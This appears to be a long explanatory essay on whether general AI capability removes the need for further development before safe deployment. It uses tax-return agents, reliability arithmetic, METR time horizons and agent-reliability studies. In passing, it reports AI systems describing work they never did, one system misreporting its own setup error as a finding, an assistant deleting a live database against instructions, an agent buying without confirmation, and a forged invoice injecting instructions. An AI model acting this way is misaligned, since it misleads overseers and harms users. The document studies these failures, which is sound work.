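# Does reaching general AI capability end the need for further development before safe deployment?

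## What "general capability" and "safe deployment" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The term first appeared in 1997, and for two decades researchers could use it loosely because no real system came near it, but that is no longer so. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he named no definition or test that would settle the matter.

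Even if Brockman is right, a hospital or an accounting firm might not be able to hand its work to the system immediately. The system might solve very hard problems but occasionally fail at easy ones. It might cost too much to run or work only on computers, and its developer might restrict who can use it. Its owners might have no good way to tell whether it is pursuing the goals they gave it.

The capability milestone is the point at which somebody first shows that a system can do a stated range of tasks, at whatever cost. The deployment gap is the time between that milestone and safe use at a stated scale, and further development is the work done in that time. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long the gap will be. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by "AGI" and "deployment".

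### Three kinds of definition

Definitions of AGI fall roughly into three groups, based on how a system performs on tests, what it does in the economy, or how closely its abilities match those of the human mind.

The behavioural approach is older than modern chatbots. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through a large collection of psychologists' definitions and boiled them down to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google.) They treated intelligence as an effect. It does not matter which mental faculties produce the success, and a machine may have faculties that people lack. Their formal version gives an agent π the score

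$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here μ runs over all computable environments, V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute the score exactly. Because V is an average over possible outcomes, two agents can earn the same score even if one performs steadily and the other varies between excellent and disastrous results. The score also leaves out price, permission and whether anyone actually uses the agent.

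Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers later made the idea more practical in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most such tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Their rule of judging potential rather than deployment matters a great deal for the deployment gap. A system that has demonstrated the required tasks at the required level counts as AGI even if nobody ever uses it outside the laboratory. They argued that requiring real-world use would bring legal, social and ethical hurdles into what should be a measurement of ability.

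OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition already includes some deployment. "Highly autonomous" describes how people run the system, without close supervision, and work yields economic value only when somebody uses it. This is why Morris and colleagues found that the definition implies a need for deployment, since a system might be technically able to do valuable work yet produce no value because the law or public opinion prevents its use.

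"Outperform" could also mean "would outperform if given the chance", in which case the charter too is about potential. But some people read it strictly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes it to require that for almost any job you would rather hire an AI than a person, and few employers would prefer an AI that was erratic, overpriced or unlawful to use. Other definitions depend even more on deployment. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists some that require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. It is hard to see how a system could meet either requirement without very wide use.

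The answer therefore depends partly on which definition is used. A system that meets the strict reading of the charter has already gone through most of its further development, while one that meets the Google DeepMind definition may still need nearly all of it.

A third way to define general capability is by comparison with human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme of ten faculties, comparing systems with a representative sample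 of adults who have finished secondary school. Neither scheme requires a system to be deployed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion (the spread of a technology through the economy). Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests cannot replace trials in the setting where people will use the system.

These yardsticks can give different verdicts on one and the same system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The economic one gave no verdict, for want of evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Helen Toner, a policy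 researcher and former OpenAI board member, traces the trouble to the unevenness of AI abilities. Had machines improved smoothly, a single system might have met all the definitions at about the same time; as it is, long intervals could separate one from the next. (Some writers deny that AGI is a milestone at all.)

Most current definitions also leave out physical abilities. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a generally intelligent machine to be able to both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained in the *Scientific American* article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection once it was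 obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

### One tax return, four events

"AI can now prepare a company's tax return" could mean that any of four events has happened, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. The example task here is preparing Form 1120, the income tax return that an ordinary corporation files in the United States.

A system reaches a capability milestone when it does a task correctly once, however many attempts that takes. For example, a model is given a company's accounts and last year's tax return and produces a completed Form 1120, which an accountant checks line by line and finds correct.

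Doing the task dependably is different from doing it once. If a firm handles 2,000 returns a season and the system gets 95 in every 100 right, it succeeds 1,900 times, but the firm has 100 wrong returns and doesn't know which they are. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), an early test of language models on personal tax returns, the models made such errors by using the wrong tax tables, miscalculating and misjudging eligibility. They would have got 15 to 20% more returns right if answers within five dollars had counted, but tax calculation allows no such margin. Those models are long out of date, but the standard they failed to meet still applies.

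Reliability includes how a system fails as well as how often. A tax return that fails the software's own checks takes somebody an hour to fix, while an invented deduction may not come to light until an audit years later. Few definitions of AGI mention reliability. Morris and colleagues discuss one exception, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires reliability comparable to that of human intelligence.

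Someone then releases the system, either to staff of the company that built it or to customers. In March 2026 the software firm TaxGPT (2026) announced an agent (a program that carries out a job of many steps by itself) that prepares personal tax returns for an accountant to sign off. The firm planned to add company returns later. A month later a competitor, Instead (2026), offered agents that prepare entire returns, including Form 1120, the US corporate income tax return. Instead reported a figure of 99.27% for approvals from tax authorities but gave no error rate.

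Established suppliers followed more cautiously in the autumn. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) described AI preparation in a major American tax package as a starting point for professional review. In November, the package's maker, Wolters Kluwer, launched similar features for Canadian firms, with tax professionals validating the information before it moves forward.

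These releases show that the events need not happen in order. A firm can release a system that is not yet dependable by itself if a competent person checks every return, though this reduces the saving. Release can also expose a drop in performance. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

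Wide use comes later still, when most companies' tax returns pass through such systems and accounting firms have changed how they hire, bill clients and train juniors. Access alone does not lead to wide use. OpenAI reports in *AI for human agency* that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing as the typical user, and describes a "capability overhang" of abilities that people could already use but mostly don't.

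In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a coarser division into the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the transformation of society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

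### The work in between, and what counts as safe

A model that has produced its first correct tax return still needs several kinds of development before it can be used safely and widely. Developers train the model itself until it stops confusing one tax table with another, or until it reports when a document is missing. They add safeguards around it, such as limits on which accounts it can open, a second system that checks its output, or a step at which a person must approve. They also build products that connect it to the ledger, the client's files and the filing system so that an accountant can use it. *TaxCalcBench* put much of the remaining work in products, concluding that language models still needed a conventional calculation engine beside them.

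Institutions have to change too. An accounting firm must decide who signs a return that no employee prepared, its insurer must decide whether to cover the firm, and the tax authority must decide whom to hold responsible for a mistake. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, treats this as a separate task in *Our principles*. He writes that society needs time to understand and integrate each new level of capability, and that the company must also build safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

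The border between model and product causes much confusion about whether a milestone has been reached. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, and accept that the same model will then appear more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. In that test, the system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Todd discusses the related view that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and lacks only scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. He replies that if nobody has built the scaffolding, nobody has AGI. His opponents would date the milestone earlier and count the scaffolding as further development, but the amount of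 work is the same either way.

How much of it a system needs, and what "safe" means, depend on what people will let the system do. Suppose a firm uses its tax model as a drafting assistant. The model fills in a form, and an accountant reads it, corrects it and signs. Safe then means that client data stay private, that the model makes only mistakes the accountant can spot, and that the accountant keeps looking for them. The last condition is easy to underrate because people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

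Now suppose the firm lets the same model run unattended. It opens the client's accounts, files the return, pays the tax and answers letters from the tax authority. Errors take effect before anyone has seen them, and some cannot be undone. Instructions hidden in a forged invoice might cause the agent to redirect a payment. An agent told to keep the tax bill low might claim a relief the client isn't entitled to. For this use, "safe" has to mean that the agent stays within its permissions, resists manipulation, stops to ask when it is unsure, and has no goals that its users would object to if they knew about them.

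Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do. Tendencies matter for the drafting assistant too, but they are the main concern for the agent, because no one reviews its actions before they take effect. Morris and colleagues make a similar point with a scale of autonomy that runs from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. Their examples of risk range from over-reliance and loss of skill at the tool end to misalignment and concentration of power at the agent end. Greater capability makes more autonomous uses possible but doesn't require anyone to choose them, so a developer who calls a system safe has to specify the use. For the same reason, a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, always concerns a stated use. A good safety case for the drafting assistant would do little to justify deploying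 the agent.

### The argument that capability is enough

Against this background it is possible to state exactly what someone must believe in order to hold that general capability ends the need for further development. Start with a system that can do most intellectual tasks, on a definition that requires no deployment. Then add five premises:

1. A system able to do a task will do it dependably.
2. The system will be affordable and available to those who could use it.
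3. Ability at a computer extends to physical work.
4. A capable system is safe to release.
5. Institutions can accept the system without new safeguards.

If all five hold, no work remains between the milestone and safe use, and the deployment gap shrinks to about the time it takes to sign up.

One premise can be true while another is false. A model that prepares tax returns without error might help a fraudster just as reliably, which would satisfy premise 1 but count against premise 4. A cheap and harmless model might still go unused because no insurer will cover the firm that uses it. Premise 3 is irrelevant to tax returns, and someone who makes the claim only about desk work can drop it, but it is essential for the work of nurses or electricians.

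Someone who gives up one or more of the premises can still argue that, even if work remains after the milestone, a system that can do most intellectual tasks can presumably do much of that work too, and do it fast. Sarma and colleagues allow for this when they remark that sufficiently capable systems might compress the stages by helping with their own deployment. OpenAI has planned on something similar for alignment research. *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed using AI to help people evaluate and monitor complex systems in the shorter term, and find better alignment techniques in the longer term. The more recent *Built for broad benefit* repeats that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes, but adds that faster technical progress makes human judgement more important.

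That claim is weaker than the fallback, since it leaves people in charge of the work and does not imply that the work will be quick. The full fallback is that further development is necessary but does not take long. For that to be true of the tax agent, the system would have to correct its own errors or train a better successor, build safeguards that its users have reason to trust, write the software that connects it to the ledger, and get the insurer and the tax authority to decide sooner.

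## Why a capable system may still be unreliable

The first of the five premises is that a system able to do a task will do it dependably. People often assume this about one another, and they are usually right. An accountant who has prepared one company's tax return correctly can usually prepare the next. The assumption is less reliable for AI agents, and the simplest reason is arithmetic.

### Small errors over many steps

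Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to prepare a company's return. It opens the ledger, classifies a payment, looks up a rate and so on. Each step goes right 99% of the time, the errors are independent of one another, and any single error spoils the return. The chance of a correct return is then

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

so an agent that hardly ever slips still gets nearly two returns in three wrong. At 99.9% per step the chance rises to about 90%. To get 99 returns in 100 right, the agent needs about 99.99% per step.

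Someone who tries the agent that gets 99% of steps right will probably see a perfect tax return within a few attempts, and could fairly announce a capability milestone. But an accountant who has to sign the next return still has little assurance that it will be correct. The same arithmetic also gives some reason for optimism. Cutting errors per step tenfold turned an agent that mostly fails into one that mostly succeeds, so a seemingly modest improvement in a model can make it useful rather suddenly.

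Real errors are not independent. An agent that mistakes the tax year will make a string of errors from that one cause. For a given error rate, this clustering leaves more tax returns free of errors. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps means an average of one error per return. If errors arrive in bunches of five, there is on average only one bunch for every five returns, and about 82% of returns have no errors.

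The sum also leaves out repair. A programmer who sees an error message fixes the bug and carries on, and agents do the same. If an agent makes errors at a rate *e* per step, and notices and fixes a share *c* of them before they do any harm, its chance of getting through *n* steps is

$$\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, an agent that catches half its errors succeeds about 61% of the time. One that catches nine in ten succeeds 90% of the time, exactly as if it had been ten times more accurate to begin with. So long chains of steps do not doom an agent, provided that it notices its mistakes and can still undo them. (A payment to the wrong account may be gone for good.)

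Noticing its own errors is the hard part for a capable system. Inc. Russia describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine leading systems each worked on 15 open problems from physics, chemistry and materials science, with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of scientific integrity. Most of these described work that the system had not done, and some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. Weak self-checking was among the most common faults, as was writing a problem down instead of solving it. More time did not help. One of the weaker systems averaged 19.5 hours a problem, while the best, GPT-6 Astra, had a median of 1.3 hours. The exact count is somewhat uncertain because GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about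 two-thirds of the time. Even so, an agent that reports work it never did has a low *c*, whatever its *e*.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Steps are an awkward unit, because nobody can say exactly where one ends and the next begins. METR uses time instead. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then lets a model try them and fits a curve of success against length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. (A two-hour horizon refers to the person's two hours. The model may need ten minutes.)

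In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these curves. Imagine that the agent runs a constant risk of fatal error for every minute of human work in the task, in the way that a radioactive atom runs a constant risk of decay. If λ is that risk, or hazard, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which now acts as a half-life. Double the length of a task and you square the chance of success: 50% becomes 25%. To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, set S(t) equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

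$$t_p=T_{50}\,\log_2(1/p)$$

The logarithm is 0.32 for 80% and 0.0145, or about 1/69, for 99%. The table shows the results for a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR's 2025 figure for GPT-5.

| Success rate wanted | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 0.32 | 44 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 21 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 12 seconds |

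A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon is as reliable as most employers would expect only on tasks that take a couple of minutes.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the delay between the first model that succeeds at a given task half the time and the first that succeeds 99% of the time. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A factor of 69 is just over six doublings, so the delay would be roughly 2.2 years. At the faster pace METR measured from 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would be about 18 months.

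The model fits the measurements only loosely. GPT-5's measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, but the formula gives 44. By itself, this gap might be noise, because the formula would be exactly right if GPT-5's true 50% horizon were 78 minutes, which is within METR's interval of 68 to 281. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is harder to explain as noise. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was about 27. No 50% horizon within METR's interval for Opus 4.5 would make the formula give a figure that low.

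In both cases success falls off sooner than a constant hazard predicts. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how well they suit the model. Suppose that half of all tasks suit it and have a half-life of ten hours, while the other half have a half-life of 20 minutes, and that each half follows Ord's formula. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is then about 73 minutes and the 80% horizon only 14, a ratio of 0.19, close to GPT-5's 0.18. If this explanation is right, the delay before dependable performance is probably longer than the 2.2 years above, unless developers learn to improve reliability directly. Users would also gain a lot from knowing in advance whether a task suits the agent, because the agent in this example could do three-hour tasks from the suitable half with 80% success.

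These figures are also less certain than they appear. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The 25-minute figure belongs with the older estimate and should not be paired with this one. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR also said that the latest models already failed relatively few of its tasks, which makes long horizons hard to measure.

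A fair objection to all of this is that people fail too. Nobody completes every month-long project, so the objection holds that a machine shouldn't have to succeed 80% or 99% of the time at every length. The people METR timed often failed. When the same sort of curve is fitted to their results, GPT-5 has the longer horizon at both 50% and 80%, and people do better only on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. That comparison depends heavily on how hard those people were trying, and METR has doubts about how well it motivated them. Still, the objection is right about fixed thresholds, because an 80% horizon is just one point on a curve and there is no special reason to treat it as the level at which a system becomes fit for use.

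An AI agent that completes accounting tasks as often as a human accountant may still be less reliable in a firm. Junior accountants ask for help when they are stuck, a partner reviews returns that look odd, and two accountants seldom make the same mistake on the same day. A firm that runs a thousand copies of one model may get the same mistake a thousand times. To be as reliable, the agent has to match accountants working with these habits and checks, which a success rate doesn't measure.

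Benchmarks may also overstate models' reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a computer can grade favour well-defined problems over the messier ones found in real work. Naam relies partly on internal OpenAI data, in which the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. GPT-5, a much older model, had already reached about even odds on tasks of that length in METR's collection. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may assign harder ones as the agents improve.

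### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A success rate of 90% can describe an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks, or one that fails a different tenth every day. It can describe an agent whose failures are typing errors or one whose failures are deleted databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure these differences. The team, at Princeton University, looked at how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and arrived at four dimensions:

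- Consistency: does the agent do the same thing when it gets the same task again?
- Robustness: does it cope when the wording, the tools or the data format change?
- Predictability: does its confidence tell you when it is likely to be wrong?
- Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how much damage follows?

"Safety" is narrow here. The team left out deliberate attacks and the question of whether an agent has the right goals.

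The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

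The researchers ran each agent on each task five times, setting the model's temperature (which controls randomness in its output) to zero where they could. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults such as tool failures with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats that the agent's tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model then checked the records of the airline conversations for broken rules.

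The researchers wanted scores that would not simply rise with accuracy. To measure consistency of outcome, they ran each task five times, scored it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, but only 0.04 if the agent succeeds in three runs out of five. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

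Accuracy rose a good deal over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks can fail in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models had low outcome consistency, meaning that agents often failed a task on one run that they could solve on another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Costs also varied widely between identical runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but took them in a different order.

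In the robustness tests, most models performed almost as well with injected faults and changed formats as without them, so agents recover well from problems that produce an error message. Rewording the request hurt many models' performance more than breaking their tools did, though the newest models handled rewording modestly better.

Agents have not consistently become better at recognising their own mistakes. Their calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models, so an agent that reports 80% confidence is now right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which answers to check. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse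 than their predecessors.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules, and most of their violations were mild or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves perfectly 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. As examples of severe failures outside the laboratory, the researchers report that an assistant from the software firm Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

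The study's evidence is limited. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and 26 airline tasks are very few. The team tried only one scaffold on each benchmark and acknowledges that another might give different results. A language model judged safety, and it has reliability problems of its own. Because the temperature was set to zero, the study may overstate the reliability of agents that people have set up for maximum accuracy. The consistency score, however, may make agents look less reliable than users would find them. Two-thirds of it measures the steps the agent takes and the resources it uses, and a client who gets a correct tax return may not care in what order the agent opened the files. The headline finding of small improvements therefore rests partly on qualities that many users could do without, though the finding about outcomes does not.

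Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that enough capability makes reliability redundant. A model that is always right is necessarily consistent, and it can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. They accept the objection for such a model but say it has no practical relevance to current agents, which still make mistakes. Two models with equal accuracy can differ in whether anyone can foresee their failures, and only foreseeable failures are easy to guard against. Rabanser and colleagues add that perfect accuracy will keep getting further away, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

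This last step is weaker than the rest. Benchmarks get harder as models improve, but a job such as completing Form 1120, the US corporate tax return, does not, so results on harder benchmarks don't show how reliable a model will be at that job. On a fixed task, accuracy can approach 100%, and consistency rises with it. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on average must succeed on five runs in a row at least 95% of the time. So premise 1 could come true one task at a time. Even then, accuracy would not show how bad the rare failure is, or whether the agent would have done as well with differently worded instructions.

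### The newest models on everyday and professional work

The models in the Princeton study are several releases old, and some users of newer ones describe a real change. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The post still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but says simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the cause.

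AI agents still often perform inconsistently when tests repeat the same task. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which draws on TechCrunch reporting, describes a benchmark called ShellBench that gave agents personal errands in a setting full of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing messages. Each agent tried each task three times under identical conditions. The top performer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of cases. Among attempts that generally produced the right result, about 10% still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents failed to account for a school pickup 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

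These failures are compatible with what One Useful Thing reports. An agent that forgets the school run has overlooked something a person would have considered. It has not hallucinated or made an arithmetic error, and nothing in its output looks wrong.

Results are better on more orderly work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for a test of financial and data analysis on real spreadsheets and reports: GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt, so a vendor could advertise the same model with either figure.

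Repeated runs show whether a model performs a task consistently, but not whether it does the task well enough for an employer. To test this, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its daily business, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to one another's work, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

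The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, insist that a task scored at 65% is a failed task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have collected the easy points, so a score of 65% does not mean that automation is two-thirds complete. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which is another case of an error going unnoticed. A person who made the same mistake might well have wondered why so many runs returned no answer.

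Three weeks later, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could make it harder for an agent to catch its own mistakes.

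The tasks were few and came from a single employer, and the graders were judging candidates for their own jobs. Some of the shortfall may reflect the employer's house style, since one complaint in October was about a cluttered chart. A defender of premise 1 could also say that the premise does not apply to a model that cannot plan a good experiment, because the model lacks the ability in the first place. That is probably right for some of the tasks. But the 17-point gap between two models that tie on benchmarks makes it harder to infer dependable work from a general measure of capability.

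Epoch's experience also shows how the shortfall closes. In October the group removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That is reliable enough for a chart, since somebody will look at it before it goes out. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step, and they expect more tasks to follow as models cross the threshold.

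### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a developer fixes every error it can find, and the agent then completes a long run of trials without a failure. This isn't enough to show that the agent is reliable, but it does support an upper limit on the failure rate, which we can calculate with a simple rule.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

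$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system completes *n* trials without failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. The trials alone don't justify a stronger claim. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996.

Under this rule, five flawless runs of all 26 airline tasks described above, or 130 trials, would show only that the agent fails less than about 2.3% of the time. The exact formula is better than the approximation for a handful of trials, and it shows that three clean runs of one ShellBench task rule out only failure rates above 63%.

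To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. An accounting firm that handles 2,000 returns a season would need fifteen seasons without an error to reach 30,000. The same calculation, with deaths instead of wrong returns, determines how many miles a driverless car must cover before anyone can call it safe.

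Software agents can be tested faster than cars, because a developer can run 30,000 trials using thousands of copies at once. The difficulty is grading the results. If an accountant needs an hour to check each tax return, checking 30,000 takes about fifteen years of full-time work. Automatic graders are faster, but any mistakes they make affect the test results.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the work to come and that the system stays the same. Rare failures tend to occur in unusual cases, such as a company that changed its accounting year halfway through a merger, and a test set may contain none of these cases. Strictly speaking, the count must start again with each new version of the model. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the few weeks between Epoch's two studies.

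Other industries supplement trials with engineering analysis. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which by the rule of three would take three billion hours without one to demonstrate. No manufacturer flies that many before certification. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts, the backups, and software that must behave the same way every time. A language model has no comparable list of parts, so its developer depends much more on trials.

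A human reviewer greatly reduces both the reliability an agent needs and the testing required to show it. Suppose a firm will tolerate one harmful error in 10,000 returns. If the agent files returns unattended, it must meet that rate on its own, and demonstrating this takes the 30,000 clean trials. If an accountant reads every return first and catches nine errors in ten, the agent can make one error in 1,000 returns and the firm still meets its target. Demonstrating that rate takes 3,000 clean trials.

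Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide use of AI coding assistants to this kind of review. The assistants' reliability is far from perfect, but a programmer checks their suggestions before using them. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but it is too unreliable to work unsupervised.

A firm could go further and review only the returns the agent is unsure about. This avoids reviewing everything, which can use up much of the labour the agent saves, but it works only if the agent is less sure of the returns it gets wrong than of those it gets right. This ability, called discrimination, is one of the qualities that have improved least.

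The reviewer's catch rate matters just as much, and depends on the kind of error. An accountant will spot a missing signature or a total that doesn't add up. A plausible figure for a calculation the agent never performed is much harder to notice, especially once a long run of correct returns has made the accountant less attentive. If the accountant catches only half the errors, the agent must err less than once in 5,000 returns, and the firm again needs 15,000 clean trials.

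## Cost and access

Premise 2 is that a general system will be affordable and available to those who could use it, which depends only partly on the price of computing. A firm that has an accountant check every tax return a model prepares must pay both the accountant and the company that runs the model. An agent that runs for a few dollars an hour can therefore cost more than a person would.

### The cost of one accepted result

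Suppose a firm runs an agent on a job, pays someone to check the result, and starts again if the result is bad. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts, the firm needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected cost of one accepted result is then

$$C=\frac{\text{cost of a run}+\text{cost of checking}}{p}$$

Suppose an AI agent costs $20 per run, checking each result costs $50, and a person would do the whole job for $400. Each accepted result costs $140 (70/0.5) if the agent succeeds half the time and $700 if it succeeds one time in ten. The break-even success rate is 70/400, or 17.5%, so an agent that fails four times in five is still slightly cheaper than the person, provided the checker catches every failure.

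Most of the $70 is human labour. Even if computing were free, the agent that succeeds one time in ten would still cost $500 per accepted result, so this firm would gain far more from a better model or a quicker way to check results than from cheaper computing. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that what matters to customers is the completed task, and that better models can complete it with fewer attempts.

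The formula applies only if a failed job might succeed on another try. If the agent always fails on a certain kind of return, the firm pays $70 for every retry and gets nothing. Trying once and passing any failure to the person is safer. This costs 70 + 400(1 − *p*) dollars, or $270 at 50% success and $430 at 10%. The break-even success rate is still 17.5%, but the firm loses only $70 on a job the agent can't do.

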